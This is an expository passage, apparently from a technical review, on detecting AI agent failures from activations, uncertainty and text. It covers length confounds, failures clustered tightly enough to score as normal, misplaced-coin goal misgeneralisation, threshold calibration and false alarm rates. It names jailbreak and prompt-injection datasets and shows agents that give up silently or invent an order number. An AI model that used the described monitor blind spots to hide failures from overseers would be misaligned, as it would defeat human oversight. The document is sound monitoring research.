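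They measure the first cause by the errors of their linear detector, which was given labelled examples of both kinds of image. They argue that no distance formula could remove those errors. Larger models trained on more data did better, but progress was slow. With the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was still below 0.95 for images that resemble ImageNet photographs but belong to none of ImageNet's categories.

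The second cause often did more damage, which is why Mahalanobis distance improved so much when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which components to keep. In the Transformer classifiers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the linear detector. But the 32 components that worked best for one collection made detection much worse on photographs of textures and living things. Likewise, an airline could find the components that separate last month's failures from its successes and still fail to detect next month's failures.

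A more accurate description of normal data doesn't solve this. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single feature has a mean of 0 in normal data and 2 in unfamiliar data, with a variance of 1 in both. Distance from the normal mean gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking by the feature's value, with no model of normal data, gives 0.92. Distance does worse because it also flags large negative values, which occur in normal data but hardly ever in unfamiliar data. But ranking by value requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar data lie on the positive side.

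The same thing happened with real activations. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the activations for each ImageNet category, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the Gaussians fit normal images steadily worse but detected unfamiliar ones steadily better.

Showing a model examples of what to reject helps only if later cases resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are like cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

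A classifier's uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for distance. A classifier can be unsure how to label a photograph of several objects, even though such photographs are common in its training data. Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones and got an AUROC of only about 0.6. Adding uncertainty to Mahalanobis distance helped some classifiers detect textures but had no clear advantage on the other two collections.

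Missing information may be less of a problem for language models than for classifiers. A classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it choose between its categories, but predicting text draws on many more distinctions. Irrelevant features are probably just as harmful in language models, because the activations also reflect a conversation's topic, style and length.

### Detectors that measure text length

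In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found that text length can account for almost all of a detector's apparent success. The study used five small language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, and most of its results come from Qwen3-0.6B. Each detector used 200 to 250 normal texts as a reference set and had to flag abnormal ones, such as spam or jailbreak prompts. The models only read the texts, so the results concern unfamiliar or unwanted input, not an agent's mistakes.

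In the texts Saghir compared, spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as normal ones, and jailbreak prompts were 3.3 times as long. A score that merely tracked length would therefore look like a good detector. To prevent this, Saghir sorted the texts into ten bands by length and compared equal numbers of normal and abnormal texts from each band. Here are the AUROCs before and after this matching:

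| What the detector measures | Spam, before | Spam, after | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of token activations and their drift between layers | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Distance from normal texts, adjusted using similar and dissimilar ones | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| How much the distance from normal changes between layers | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
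| Mahalanobis distance on nine summary features | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

When length was held equal, the detector that had seemed best on spam performed barely better than chance, while one that had seemed useless performed well. The nine summary features in the last row describe how activations change from layer to layer, such as how far their direction turns.

Matching discards texts whose lengths appear in only one group. This left only 30% of the spam test texts for the nine-feature detector, so the matched result may not hold for very short or very long messages.

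An airline could make the same mistake. Its failed runs will be shorter than successful ones if its agent tends to give up early, and longer if it tends to repeat the same steps. Either difference could affect the activations. The airline can check by comparing failed and successful runs with similar numbers of steps and tokens. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, a simple step counter could replace the monitor and would need almost no computation.

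### How a displaced group can score as normal

With texts matched for length, Mahalanobis distance on the nine features had an AUROC of 0.444 on tweets containing hate speech, so hateful tweets tended to score as more normal than ordinary ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the same features reached 0.644. On toxic messages to a chatbot, the classifier had 0.656 and the distance 0.457. The features therefore contained some limited information about the difference, but the distance ranked the texts the wrong way round. Reviewers who read the highest-scoring tweets first would find less hate speech than if they picked tweets at random.

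Saghir explains the reversal by splitting the average squared distance into two parts. The squared distance of an activation h from the reference mean μ is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ P (h − μ)

where P is the inverse of the reference covariance matrix. Now take any group of activations, such as the hateful tweets, with its own mean ν and covariance C. The deviation from the reference mean can be written as the deviation from the group's own mean plus the distance between the two means:

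h − μ = (h − ν) + (ν − μ)

Substituting this into the formula gives three terms:

d² = (h − ν)ᵀ P (h − ν) + 2(ν − μ)ᵀ P (h − ν) + (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ)

Averaging over the group removes the middle term, because deviations from the group's own mean average to zero. The average of the first term is tr(PC), which divides the group's variance in each direction by the normal variance there and adds up the results. So

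average d² = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

The centre term, (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ), grows as the group's mean moves away from the reference mean. The spread term, tr(PC), grows as the group's members become more varied. For the reference set, the centre term is 0 and the spread term equals the number of dimensions. None of this requires the data to be Gaussian.

A group can therefore lie far from normal and still have a low average score if its members are similar enough to one another. Suppose an agent's failures lie 20 standard deviations from the normal mean in one direction, but have only 80% of the normal variance in every direction. With 4,096 dimensions, their centre term is 20² = 400 and their spread term is 0.8 × 4,096, about 3,277. The total of 3,677 is well below the normal average of 4,096. If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC is below 0.001, so nearly every failure scores as more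 normal than nearly every success. A classifier that used only that direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

An agent that gives up with the same apology every time might produce a tight group like this. Widely varied successful runs make the problem more likely because they increase the normal variance against which the detector measures everything else.

Here are the differences Saghir measured between abnormal and normal texts of matched length, using texts that played no part in choosing the features:

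| Abnormal texts | Centre term | Spread term | Total | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Toxic messages to a chatbot | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Toxic comments on news sites | +0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 | 0.467 |
| Ironic tweets | +0.27 | −1.75 | −1.48 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreak prompts | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

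The abnormal group's centre was farther from the reference in all six cases. In four of them, the group was also clustered tightly enough to outweigh this distance, and the ranking reversed. Most of these reversals are small, and for the toxic chatbot messages the AUROC's uncertainty range includes 0.5. But a different detector, which measured distance to the ten nearest neighbours in the final layer, did much worse on those messages, with an AUROC of 0.302.

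Saghir tested whether spread affects the ranking by moving the abnormal points towards or away from their own centre until their spread term matched that of the normal texts. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic chatbot messages. It fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, where the abnormal texts had been more varied than the normal ones. On the news-site comments, it reached only 0.488, even though the abnormal texts now had the higher average squared distance. AUROC compares individual texts, so a few very distant ones can raise the average distance without changing many of the comparisons.

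An operator can't use this adjustment as a fix, because it requires knowing which texts are abnormal. A detector that also flags unusually small distances would catch the tight group in the 4,096-dimensional example. Saghir tried a version that gives a high score to any distance rare among normal texts. It raised the AUROC on the news-site comments only from 0.468 to 0.502, and lowered it from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreaks and from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

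### Where the ranking pointed the right way

Distance worked on spam and, less certainly, on jailbreaks. The held-out jailbreak result rests on only 18 matched texts of each kind, although the AUROC on the larger development set was 0.850. The benign prompts and the jailbreaks also came from different sources, so the detector may have picked up differences between the sources.

Saghir also checked ten other datasets and found no further clear reversals, so reversal is a risk on particular tasks rather than the usual result. Five of the datasets gave AUROCs clearly above chance, including 0.711 for prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) and 0.687 for a change of news topic. The other five were inconclusive.

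The detectors did best when the subject changed. A detector using nearest neighbours in the final layer of Qwen3-0.6B separated sports news from world news with an AUROC of 0.904. It scored 0.806 on new kinds of request to a voice assistant, but only 0.573 on new kinds of request to a bank. The bank's customers are the closest match to the airline's passengers, since each group writes about a few subjects in similar words. This suggests that the airline's monitor would detect a request for a poem much more easily than a request for an unusual kind of refund.

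Saghir recommends testing such a detector on representative examples of the task before deploying it. For an agent, that means collecting labelled failures, though fewer than it takes to train a good classifier. With 30 failures and a large number of successes, a useless detector would still score above 0.6 or below 0.4 about one time in twenty. Distinguishing a slightly reversed score of 0.44 from chance would take roughly 90 failures.

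## Whether novelty scores catch failures by acting agents

Naagarajan and Streif tested their customer-service monitor on their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, which contains 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B. The agent attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks four times each, while another language model played the customer. Only 64 runs succeeded. The benchmark is named after silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal without crashing or reporting an error.

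The monitor measured the diagonal distance between each step's activation and the average trusted activation, then took the maximum over the run. It never scored a successful run against a reference that included that run. The AUROC was 0.787, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.708 to 0.857. Monitors that don't use activations did worse:

| What the monitor uses | Both desks | Airline | Retail |
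| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unusual sequences of tool calls | 0.619 | – | – |
| Distance from the text of trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| A language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read each transcript and labeled 99% of the runs failures. The AUROC in the table uses the probability of failure the judge assigned to each run, but even this finer ranking was no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same handover to a human as a failed one, and the difference shows only in the database. A judge with access to the database might do much better, but would cost more to run.

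The text detector's performance depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller collection of 165 runs, where GPT-4o played the customer, the text detector had an AUROC of 0.805 and the activation detector had 0.781. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model, the text detector's AUROC fell to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose slightly to 0.810. This is a good reason to prefer activations, because an airline can't choose how its passengers write.

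### How much of the signal is length

A run's maximum score tends to rise with its length. To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each score from the logarithm of the transcript's length, then ranked the runs by how far their scores lay above or below the line. The AUROC for activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679, a loss of more than a third of the monitor's advantage over chance.

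Step count is a stronger baseline than transcript length. On airline runs, it scored 0.769, almost the same as the 0.783 for activations. Activations had a large advantage only on retail runs, and only 18 of those succeeded. When airline and retail runs are combined, the confidence intervals for activations and step count also overlap, so an airline should try a step counter first.

### Which failures the monitor caught

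In most of the failures, the agent gave up. In one run, a larger agent, Llama-3.1-70B, looked up a passenger's details and then transferred them to a person without changing the reservation. The transcript contains no error and reads like good service. A search of the transcripts for phrases typical of giving up had an AUROC of only 0.594, so the monitor was detecting more than the wording of the handover.

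Some failed runs contain a visible warning because one of the agent's tool calls returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with such an error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes from several batches. The AUROC for activations was 0.624, with a confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720, which they call "the honest headline" for failures with no surface sign.

The monitor was better at catching failures in which the agent had tried to change a record and got it wrong. In the smaller collection, its AUROC was 0.902 on the 82 failures of this kind and 0.763 on the other 62, in which the agent gave up without changing anything. Both figures are somewhat too high because the monitor's reference set included the successful runs it was scoring. In one of the 82 failures, the agent tried to exchange an item using an order number it had made up, #W0000000. The activation was far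 from normal even though the request looked ordinary as text.

Failures where the agent gave up immediately were harder to detect from activations. In 27 of the 144 failures in the smaller collection, the agent took only one action, such as transferring the customer straight away, so the monitor had a single activation to score. The text detector flagged some of these because the handover message was distinctive.

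With thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, activation scores caught 80 of the 144 failures and text scores caught 90. Together they caught 108, though using both could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 20%. Most alerts would also be false in a deployment where failures are rare.

The evidence from other agents is limited. Mistral-Small-24B completed 20 of 50 airline tasks, and the AUROC for activations was 0.64, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.80, which includes chance. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.834, but that estimate is based on only 11 successful runs. SILENT-Bench is therefore mainly evidence about one small model that fails nine times in ten, and an agent that a company would deploy may fail in other ways.

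### Wrong answers in maths and finance

To test more models, Naagarajan and Streif gave agents a calculator and two easier kinds of task. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and FinQA consists of numerical questions about companies' financial reports. A failure in these tests is a confident wrong answer.

| Task and model | Successes / runs | Transcript length | Text | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
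| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 29 / 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 852 / 1,319 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Maths, Mistral-Small-24B | 233 / 300 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-32B | 256 / 300 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 58 / 191 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Finance, Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 191 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Finance, Mistral-Small-24B | 97 / 191 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

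Activations beat the text detector in six of the seven tests. They beat transcript length in only four, tied with it in one and did worse in two. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B on maths, which has by far the most runs. Activations led both the text detector and transcript length there by about 0.15.

Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong answer changes the activation less than giving up does. The results also depend on the combination of task and model. Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest AUROC for activations on maths and the highest on finance. An operator therefore can't infer from one task how well the monitor will work on another, even with the same model.

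### An agent that apparently never noticed the coin

All these tests ranked runs that had already finished, so they don't show whether an alert would come early enough for someone to help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues had tested this two years earlier in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, but in the test it could be anywhere.

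The agent had learned to run to the right, which had always led to the coin in training. In the test, it often jumped over the coin and carried on to the wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help at any step. When it asked, a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, chose the next move. They ran 1,000 levels with each method of deciding when to ask and compared the results at equal rates of asking.

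The first triggers tested measured how unsure the agent was about its next move. The agent usually asked for help at the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, even though that was the main difference from training.

They then tried Deep SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal data, hoping it would flag the misplaced coin immediately. With Deep SVDD applied to its last hidden layer, the agent reached the coin more often than with the uncertainty triggers, but no more often than with the random baseline. The team found no connection between Deep SVDD's requests for help and the coin's appearance in the middle of a level. Asking for help at random beat the uncertainty triggers by a wide margin, probably because it spread the help over the whole level, and the help therefore often came before the agent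 had passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues showed that a better trigger was possible by using reinforcement learning to train two triggers on the test levels, which a real operator couldn't do. Both did far better than requesting help at random. The trigger given the screen image requested help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger given only the agent's hidden layer requested help at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the agent was liable to jump over a coin.

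They infer that the hidden layer didn't represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed to recognise the coin, because running to the right was enough to earn the reward. If they are correct, no novelty detector on that layer could flag a misplaced coin.

But the hidden layer did contain useful information, since the second trained trigger used it to ask for help at the right moments. Deep SVDD couldn't learn when to ask because it looks for unusual situations, and ledges were presumably common in training too. Learning that help is valuable at ledges requires data on what happens after the agent reaches one.

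### Nineteen more environments

CoinRun is only one game, and its agent might have been unusually insensitive to changes. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 19 environments in the YRC-Bench benchmark: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In each, an agent that had mastered the training tasks faced a changed version of them and could hand control to an expert program at any step.

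The test subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for each request for help, and it was repeated with penalties of several sizes. At the largest penalty, an agent that left every step to the expert would have a reward of about zero. This measure is more practical than AUROC because a trigger gets credit only if the help improves the outcome by more than the penalty.

Setting the threshold was difficult because the agent couldn't practise with the expert. Danesh and colleagues solved this by training a weaker agent on only a few tasks and having the original agent act as its expert. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks. Using the real expert and the changed tasks to choose the threshold barely improved the results in most environments. An operator without examples of failures could try the same approach. However, the team left out environments where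 it couldn't get the weaker agent to perform enough like the original on the changed tasks.

Triggers based on the agent's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly the games and robot tasks. Asking at random, at a rate chosen the same way as the thresholds, beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. No trigger was consistently good, and the most successful one came first in only three environments.

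As in CoinRun, much better results were possible. Triggers trained with reinforcement learning on the changed tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15, these triggers worked better when given direct observations of the environment than when given only the agent's hidden layer or outputs. Agents that have learned only to act alone may not develop a clear internal signal that they need help.

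These results are stronger evidence against Deep SVDD than against novelty detection in general. Danesh and colleagues used no other novelty detector, though they applied it to every combination of the raw observation, the hidden layer and the action probabilities. Deep SVDD was also the weakest detector in Chen and colleagues' tests on harmful text, far behind Mahalanobis distance. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour trigger might have done better in these environments too. Comparison with the random baseline is still important for any detector, because occasional help at random times can be more useful than help that consistently comes late.

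### Robots that follow written instructions

Seligmann and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on robots, whose failures have physical consequences. The robots were controlled by two vision-language-action models, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion. They ran each model about 80 times on each of several real tasks, such as placing blocks precisely or working with a drawer. They set the threshold using 20 successful runs, aiming for a false alarm rate of about 5%.

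Each cell gives the recall followed by the false alarm rate. The combined monitor also raises an alert when the robot's successive plans disagree.

| Task and model | Activations alone | Combined monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 7% / 0% | 52% / 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 3% / 0% | 82% / 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% / 7% | 96% / 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% / 12% | 69% / 33% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% / 7% | 100% / 14% |
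| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% / 5% | 89% / 12% |
| Stacking, X-VLA | 87% / 0% | 89% / 0% |
| Stacking, π0.5 | 53% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 89% / 17% | 92% / 17% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 24% / 0% | 33% / 0% |

With activations alone, the same method caught every failure by one model in the kitchen and almost none by the other. Part of the reason is that 20 runs are too few to set a threshold, since one odd success among them can push it above the scores of most failures. On the blocks task, X-VLA's failures generally scored higher than its successes, so a lower threshold would have caught far more than 7% of them.

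The false alarm rates are just as uncertain. X-VLA failed at stacking so often that only about one successful run remained for the test, so its 0% rate there means very little. Its 17% rate on the mixer task probably comes from one false alarm in six successful runs.

π0.5 was harder to monitor than X-VLA in simulation too. There, Seligmann and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. For Mahalanobis distance, it averaged 0.87 with X-VLA and 0.64 with π0.5. Checking whether successive plans agree did better, at 0.96 and 0.75. These areas also depend on how often each model fails, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the one between models.

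Disagreement between plans detects jerky movements, while activation distance tends to detect a robot that keeps retrying the same movement or falls back on a default one. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. Customer-service agents also often stopped early, but Naagarajan and Streif's monitor detected many of those runs, so success with one kind of agent doesn't reliably predict success with another.

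### What happens on a new task

Park and colleagues tested whether detectors for robots still work on tasks that were not in the runs used to fit them. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that the detector doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Robot model and setting | Mahalanobis, familiar / new tasks | Nearest neighbour, familiar / new tasks | Trained on labelled runs, familiar / new tasks |
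| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.758 / 0.639 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| π0, simulated | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.580 / 0.623 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.637 / 0.611 | 0.535 / 0.704 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.683 / 0.681 | 0.674 / 0.658 | 0.966 / 0.914 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.779 / 0.630 | 0.693 / 0.644 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

With OpenVLA, Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 0.513 on new tasks, little better than chance. At that accuracy, a monitor that flagged 20% of good runs would catch only about 23% of failures. This is probably because even successful runs are unfamiliar when the task is new. But on the real cubes, Mahalanobis distance did about as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, and the nearest-neighbour detector scored higher on new tasks in two of the simulated tests.

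Park and colleagues also gave these distance detectors activations from failed runs, so they had the same information as the trained detector. A distance detector fitted only to successful runs might do worse. The trained detector is a small recurrent network that processes a run step by step and learns from one label per run, success or failure. Of these three methods, it had the highest balanced accuracy in every column of the simulated tests and on the real robot. An operator who can run a robot often enough to collect failures should therefore train a detector on them.

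### Asking when the agent is unsure

An agent's uncertainty about its next action is easier to measure than how far its activations are from normal, because it doesn't require a reference set. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses this uncertainty to decide when a small language model should hand a decision to a larger one. The small model reasons about the situation and then writes an action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

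To test whether uncertainty predicts mistakes, researchers ran Qwen3-80B on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. GPT-5.2 labelled 856 of the 2,411 steps as mistakes, such as repeatedly returning to the same room. The AUROC was 0.710 for the average uncertainty over the words of the action and 0.704 for the probability of the whole action. The same measures reached only 0.596 and 0.682 when applied to the reasoning.

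These figures aren't comparable with SILENT-Bench's 0.787, because they come from ranking steps instead of whole runs and depend on another model's judgement, but they are high enough to be useful. In ALFWorld and a set of grid mazes, handing about 15% of decisions to a larger model could match the success rate of using it throughout. Human review of flagged steps might help similarly, though Piatrashyn and colleagues tested handing decisions only to larger models.

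They also found that each intervention affects later alerts. They had set the threshold using runs by the small model alone, so once the larger model started making some of the decisions, later steps had a different range of uncertainty and the number of requests differed slightly from the planned number. Human review could cause a similar problem for a novelty detector. After a staff member corrects a booking, the conversation contains something that may be missing from every trusted run, so the next few steps may look abnormal too.

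Uncertainty isn't consistently better or worse than novelty at catching failures. Confidence triggers beat Deep SVDD in many of the games, but novelty detection did better with OpenVLA. Park and colleagues tested four measures of OpenVLA's uncertainty about each movement, and all four had a balanced accuracy between 0.49 and 0.53 on both familiar and new tasks. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.758 on familiar tasks and 0.639 on new ones.

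### Training a probe to predict success

A probe can also learn from past runs which activations precede success. Lugoloobi and colleagues (2026) showed that such probes can predict, before a language model starts writing, whether it will complete a task. Naagarajan and Streif trained a similar probe on 144 failed and 21 successful customer-service runs. Its AUROC was 0.793, lower than the 0.842 they report for their novelty detector.

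This comparison is unfair to the probe, which never saw its test runs in training. The comparable figure for the novelty detector is the 0.781 it reached when it scored each run against a reference that excluded that run. The two methods are therefore about equally good on these runs, even though 21 successes is very few to train a probe with 4,096 inputs. With more labelled runs, the probe would probably do better.

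Naagarajan and Streif added up the activation distance, the text distance and a check for tool errors with equal weights, which gave an AUROC of 0.859. Using labelled failures to choose the weights raised it only to 0.862. An operator with a few labelled failures would therefore do better to use them to test the monitor than to adjust these weights.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can have a high AUROC by identifying which tasks are hard, without detecting anything about the individual run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easier task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the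 harder one 0.9 would have an AUROC of 0.9 across all twenty runs, even though it can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder task and the success is on the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task, so the scores are equal and each pair counts as half.
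- In one pair, the failure is on the easier task and the success is on the harder one, so the ranking is wrong.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, it is exactly 0.5, because the predictor can't tell one attempt from another.

This problem is much worse in a large benchmark, where nearly all pairs compare different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined several large collections of repeated attempts, mostly at programming tasks, and found that more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945, but its AUROC within a task was 0.500.

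A predictor can work without earlier attempts at the same task. Ge and colleagues predicted success on new programming tasks with an AUROC of 0.841 from properties of the task alone. A version that used only the problem statement reached 0.786. Published AUROCs for monitors that watch the agent at work are often between 0.85 and 0.94, so much of these monitors' success could come from recognising hard tasks.

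Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same agent. They tested published monitors, probes on hidden states and predictors based on the agent's behaviour. All were weak early in a run, when the monitors had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run, when less time remains to help, and for weaker agents.

SILENT-Bench may therefore overstate how well novelty scores catch failures. Its agent is weak, and its AUROC of 0.787 combines runs from 165 tasks, some of which are surely harder than others. Each task has four attempts, so comparing failures with successes on the same task would show how much of the signal comes from the run rather than the task. But with only 64 successes, the estimate would be imprecise.

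The distinction matters most when a monitor interrupts the agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping unpromising runs early saves enough computing to be worthwhile only if the AUROC within a task reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. They also cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor that predicted failure well still lowered an agent's success rate, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. Human review has different drawbacks, so the same cut-off need not apply, but unnecessary interruptions can still do harm.

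Knowing that a task is hard is still useful. Under a fixed computing budget, choosing which tasks got more attempts worked better than stopping runs early. An airline could similarly compute a novelty score from the first activation after a passenger explains the problem, and send the hardest requests straight to staff. This would require the score to track difficulty, but not to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same request.

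## Thresholds, false alarms and the reviewer's workload

A monitor can rank inputs well and still never alert anyone. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted Mahalanobis distance to newsgroup posts and tested it on sentences from an unrelated collection. The AUROC was 0.84, but with the threshold set so that only about 5% of normal posts would exceed it, the detector flagged none of the unrelated sentences. A few normal posts must have had very high scores, and the threshold had to be above most of them.

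### Setting the threshold from good runs

As in the airline example, the operator sets the threshold at the score that only a chosen share, α, of successful runs exceed. This score is the (1 − α) quantile, and the operator should estimate it from successful runs kept out of the reference set.

With only a few held-out runs, this quantile is unreliable. Conformal prediction corrects for that by giving each new run a p-value, using a formula set out in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026):

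p = (number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out runs, and the monitor raises an alert if p is at most α. The ten good rebooking runs from the earlier example had scores from 0.71 to 1.52. A new run scoring 1.41 has one held-out score above it, so p = 2/11, or 0.18, and the monitor raises no alert at α = 10%. The simple threshold of 1.3 would have flagged this run. Only a score above 1.52 gives p = 1/11, or 0.09. At α = 5%, no score could raise an alert, because ten runs can't produce a p-value below 0.09.

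The formula relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the held-out runs and the new good run were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, and it is the highest one time in eleven. This holds whatever the scores measure. A detector that produced random numbers would also keep its false alarm rate at 10%, so the guarantee is not evidence that the detector catches failures.

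The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs an operator might have held out. With 20 good runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, and there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that more than a tenth of future good runs will exceed it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) good runs for its own threshold to keep the false alarm rate below α with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 5%, it needs 29 good runs for a 10% false alarm rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. At these minimum numbers the threshold is still the highest score of any good run, so one successful run with an unusually high score can put the threshold above the scores of most failures. With more runs, the operator can set a lower threshold.

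When a score takes only a few values, even the strictest threshold can produce too many false alarms. The monitor in Huang, Hu and colleagues' *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns from past outcomes and sorts unfinished runs into a small number of risk states. At a 10% false alarm budget, 25 of the 48 trained versions never raised an alert, because good runs had reached even the highest-risk state too often to flag it within the budget. The best version, on customer-service tasks, caught 84% of failures with 9% false alarms.

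### When the traffic changes

Suppose the scores of good runs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 10% of them. If new traffic raises every score by half a standard deviation, the monitor flags 22% of good runs, even if the agent works as well as before. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the monitor flags 39%.

Harmless changes can cause many more false alarms than this. When Li and colleagues tested film-review sentences from the same collection they had calibrated on, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors each rejected about 5%, as intended. They then calibrated on bank customers' questions and tested versions that a language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis detector rejected all of them and the nearest-neighbour detector 73%. One model did all the rewording, so its style may have been unusually easy to detect. But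 an airline could face the same problem once passengers start using AI assistants to write their messages.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, by Sunny Dubey, reports that a monitor that reads telemetry raised false alarms on 75% of good runs after a change of model. When the agent sampled its words more randomly, the monitor flagged 36% of good runs, even though Dubey had recalibrated it on runs with the same randomness.

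Some changes leave the threshold valid. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately when a robot gets a new task, but the scores of successful runs were similar on new and familiar tasks. In Gupta, Kaur and colleagues' *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), the false alarm rate stayed within its limit at every setting for one specialised language model and at most settings for another. Operators have to check whether the threshold remains valid on their own traffic.

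### Most alerts are false when failures are rare

Even a threshold that works as intended produces mostly false alarms if the agent rarely fails. If a share π of runs fail,

precision = recall × π ÷ (recall × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

Naagarajan and Streif applied this formula to their combined detector, which adds activation distance, text distance and tool errors. At a 10% false alarm rate, its recall was 63%. If an airline's agent handles 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail, the detector catches about 32 failures, misses 18 and flags 95 of the 950 good runs. A quarter of its 127 alerts are failures. If just 10 runs fail, it catches about 6, misses 4 and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision falls to 6%.

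Here is the same calculation for three thresholds:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5% | 29 | 21 | 48 | 38% |
| 50 | 10% | 32 | 18 | 95 | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 35 | 15 | 190 | 16% |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 4 | 50 | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% |
| 10 | 20% | 7 | 3 | 198 | 3% |

With 50 failures, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 10% adds about 17 false alarms for each extra failure caught, and raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 25. The stricter threshold seems better here unless failures are very harmful.

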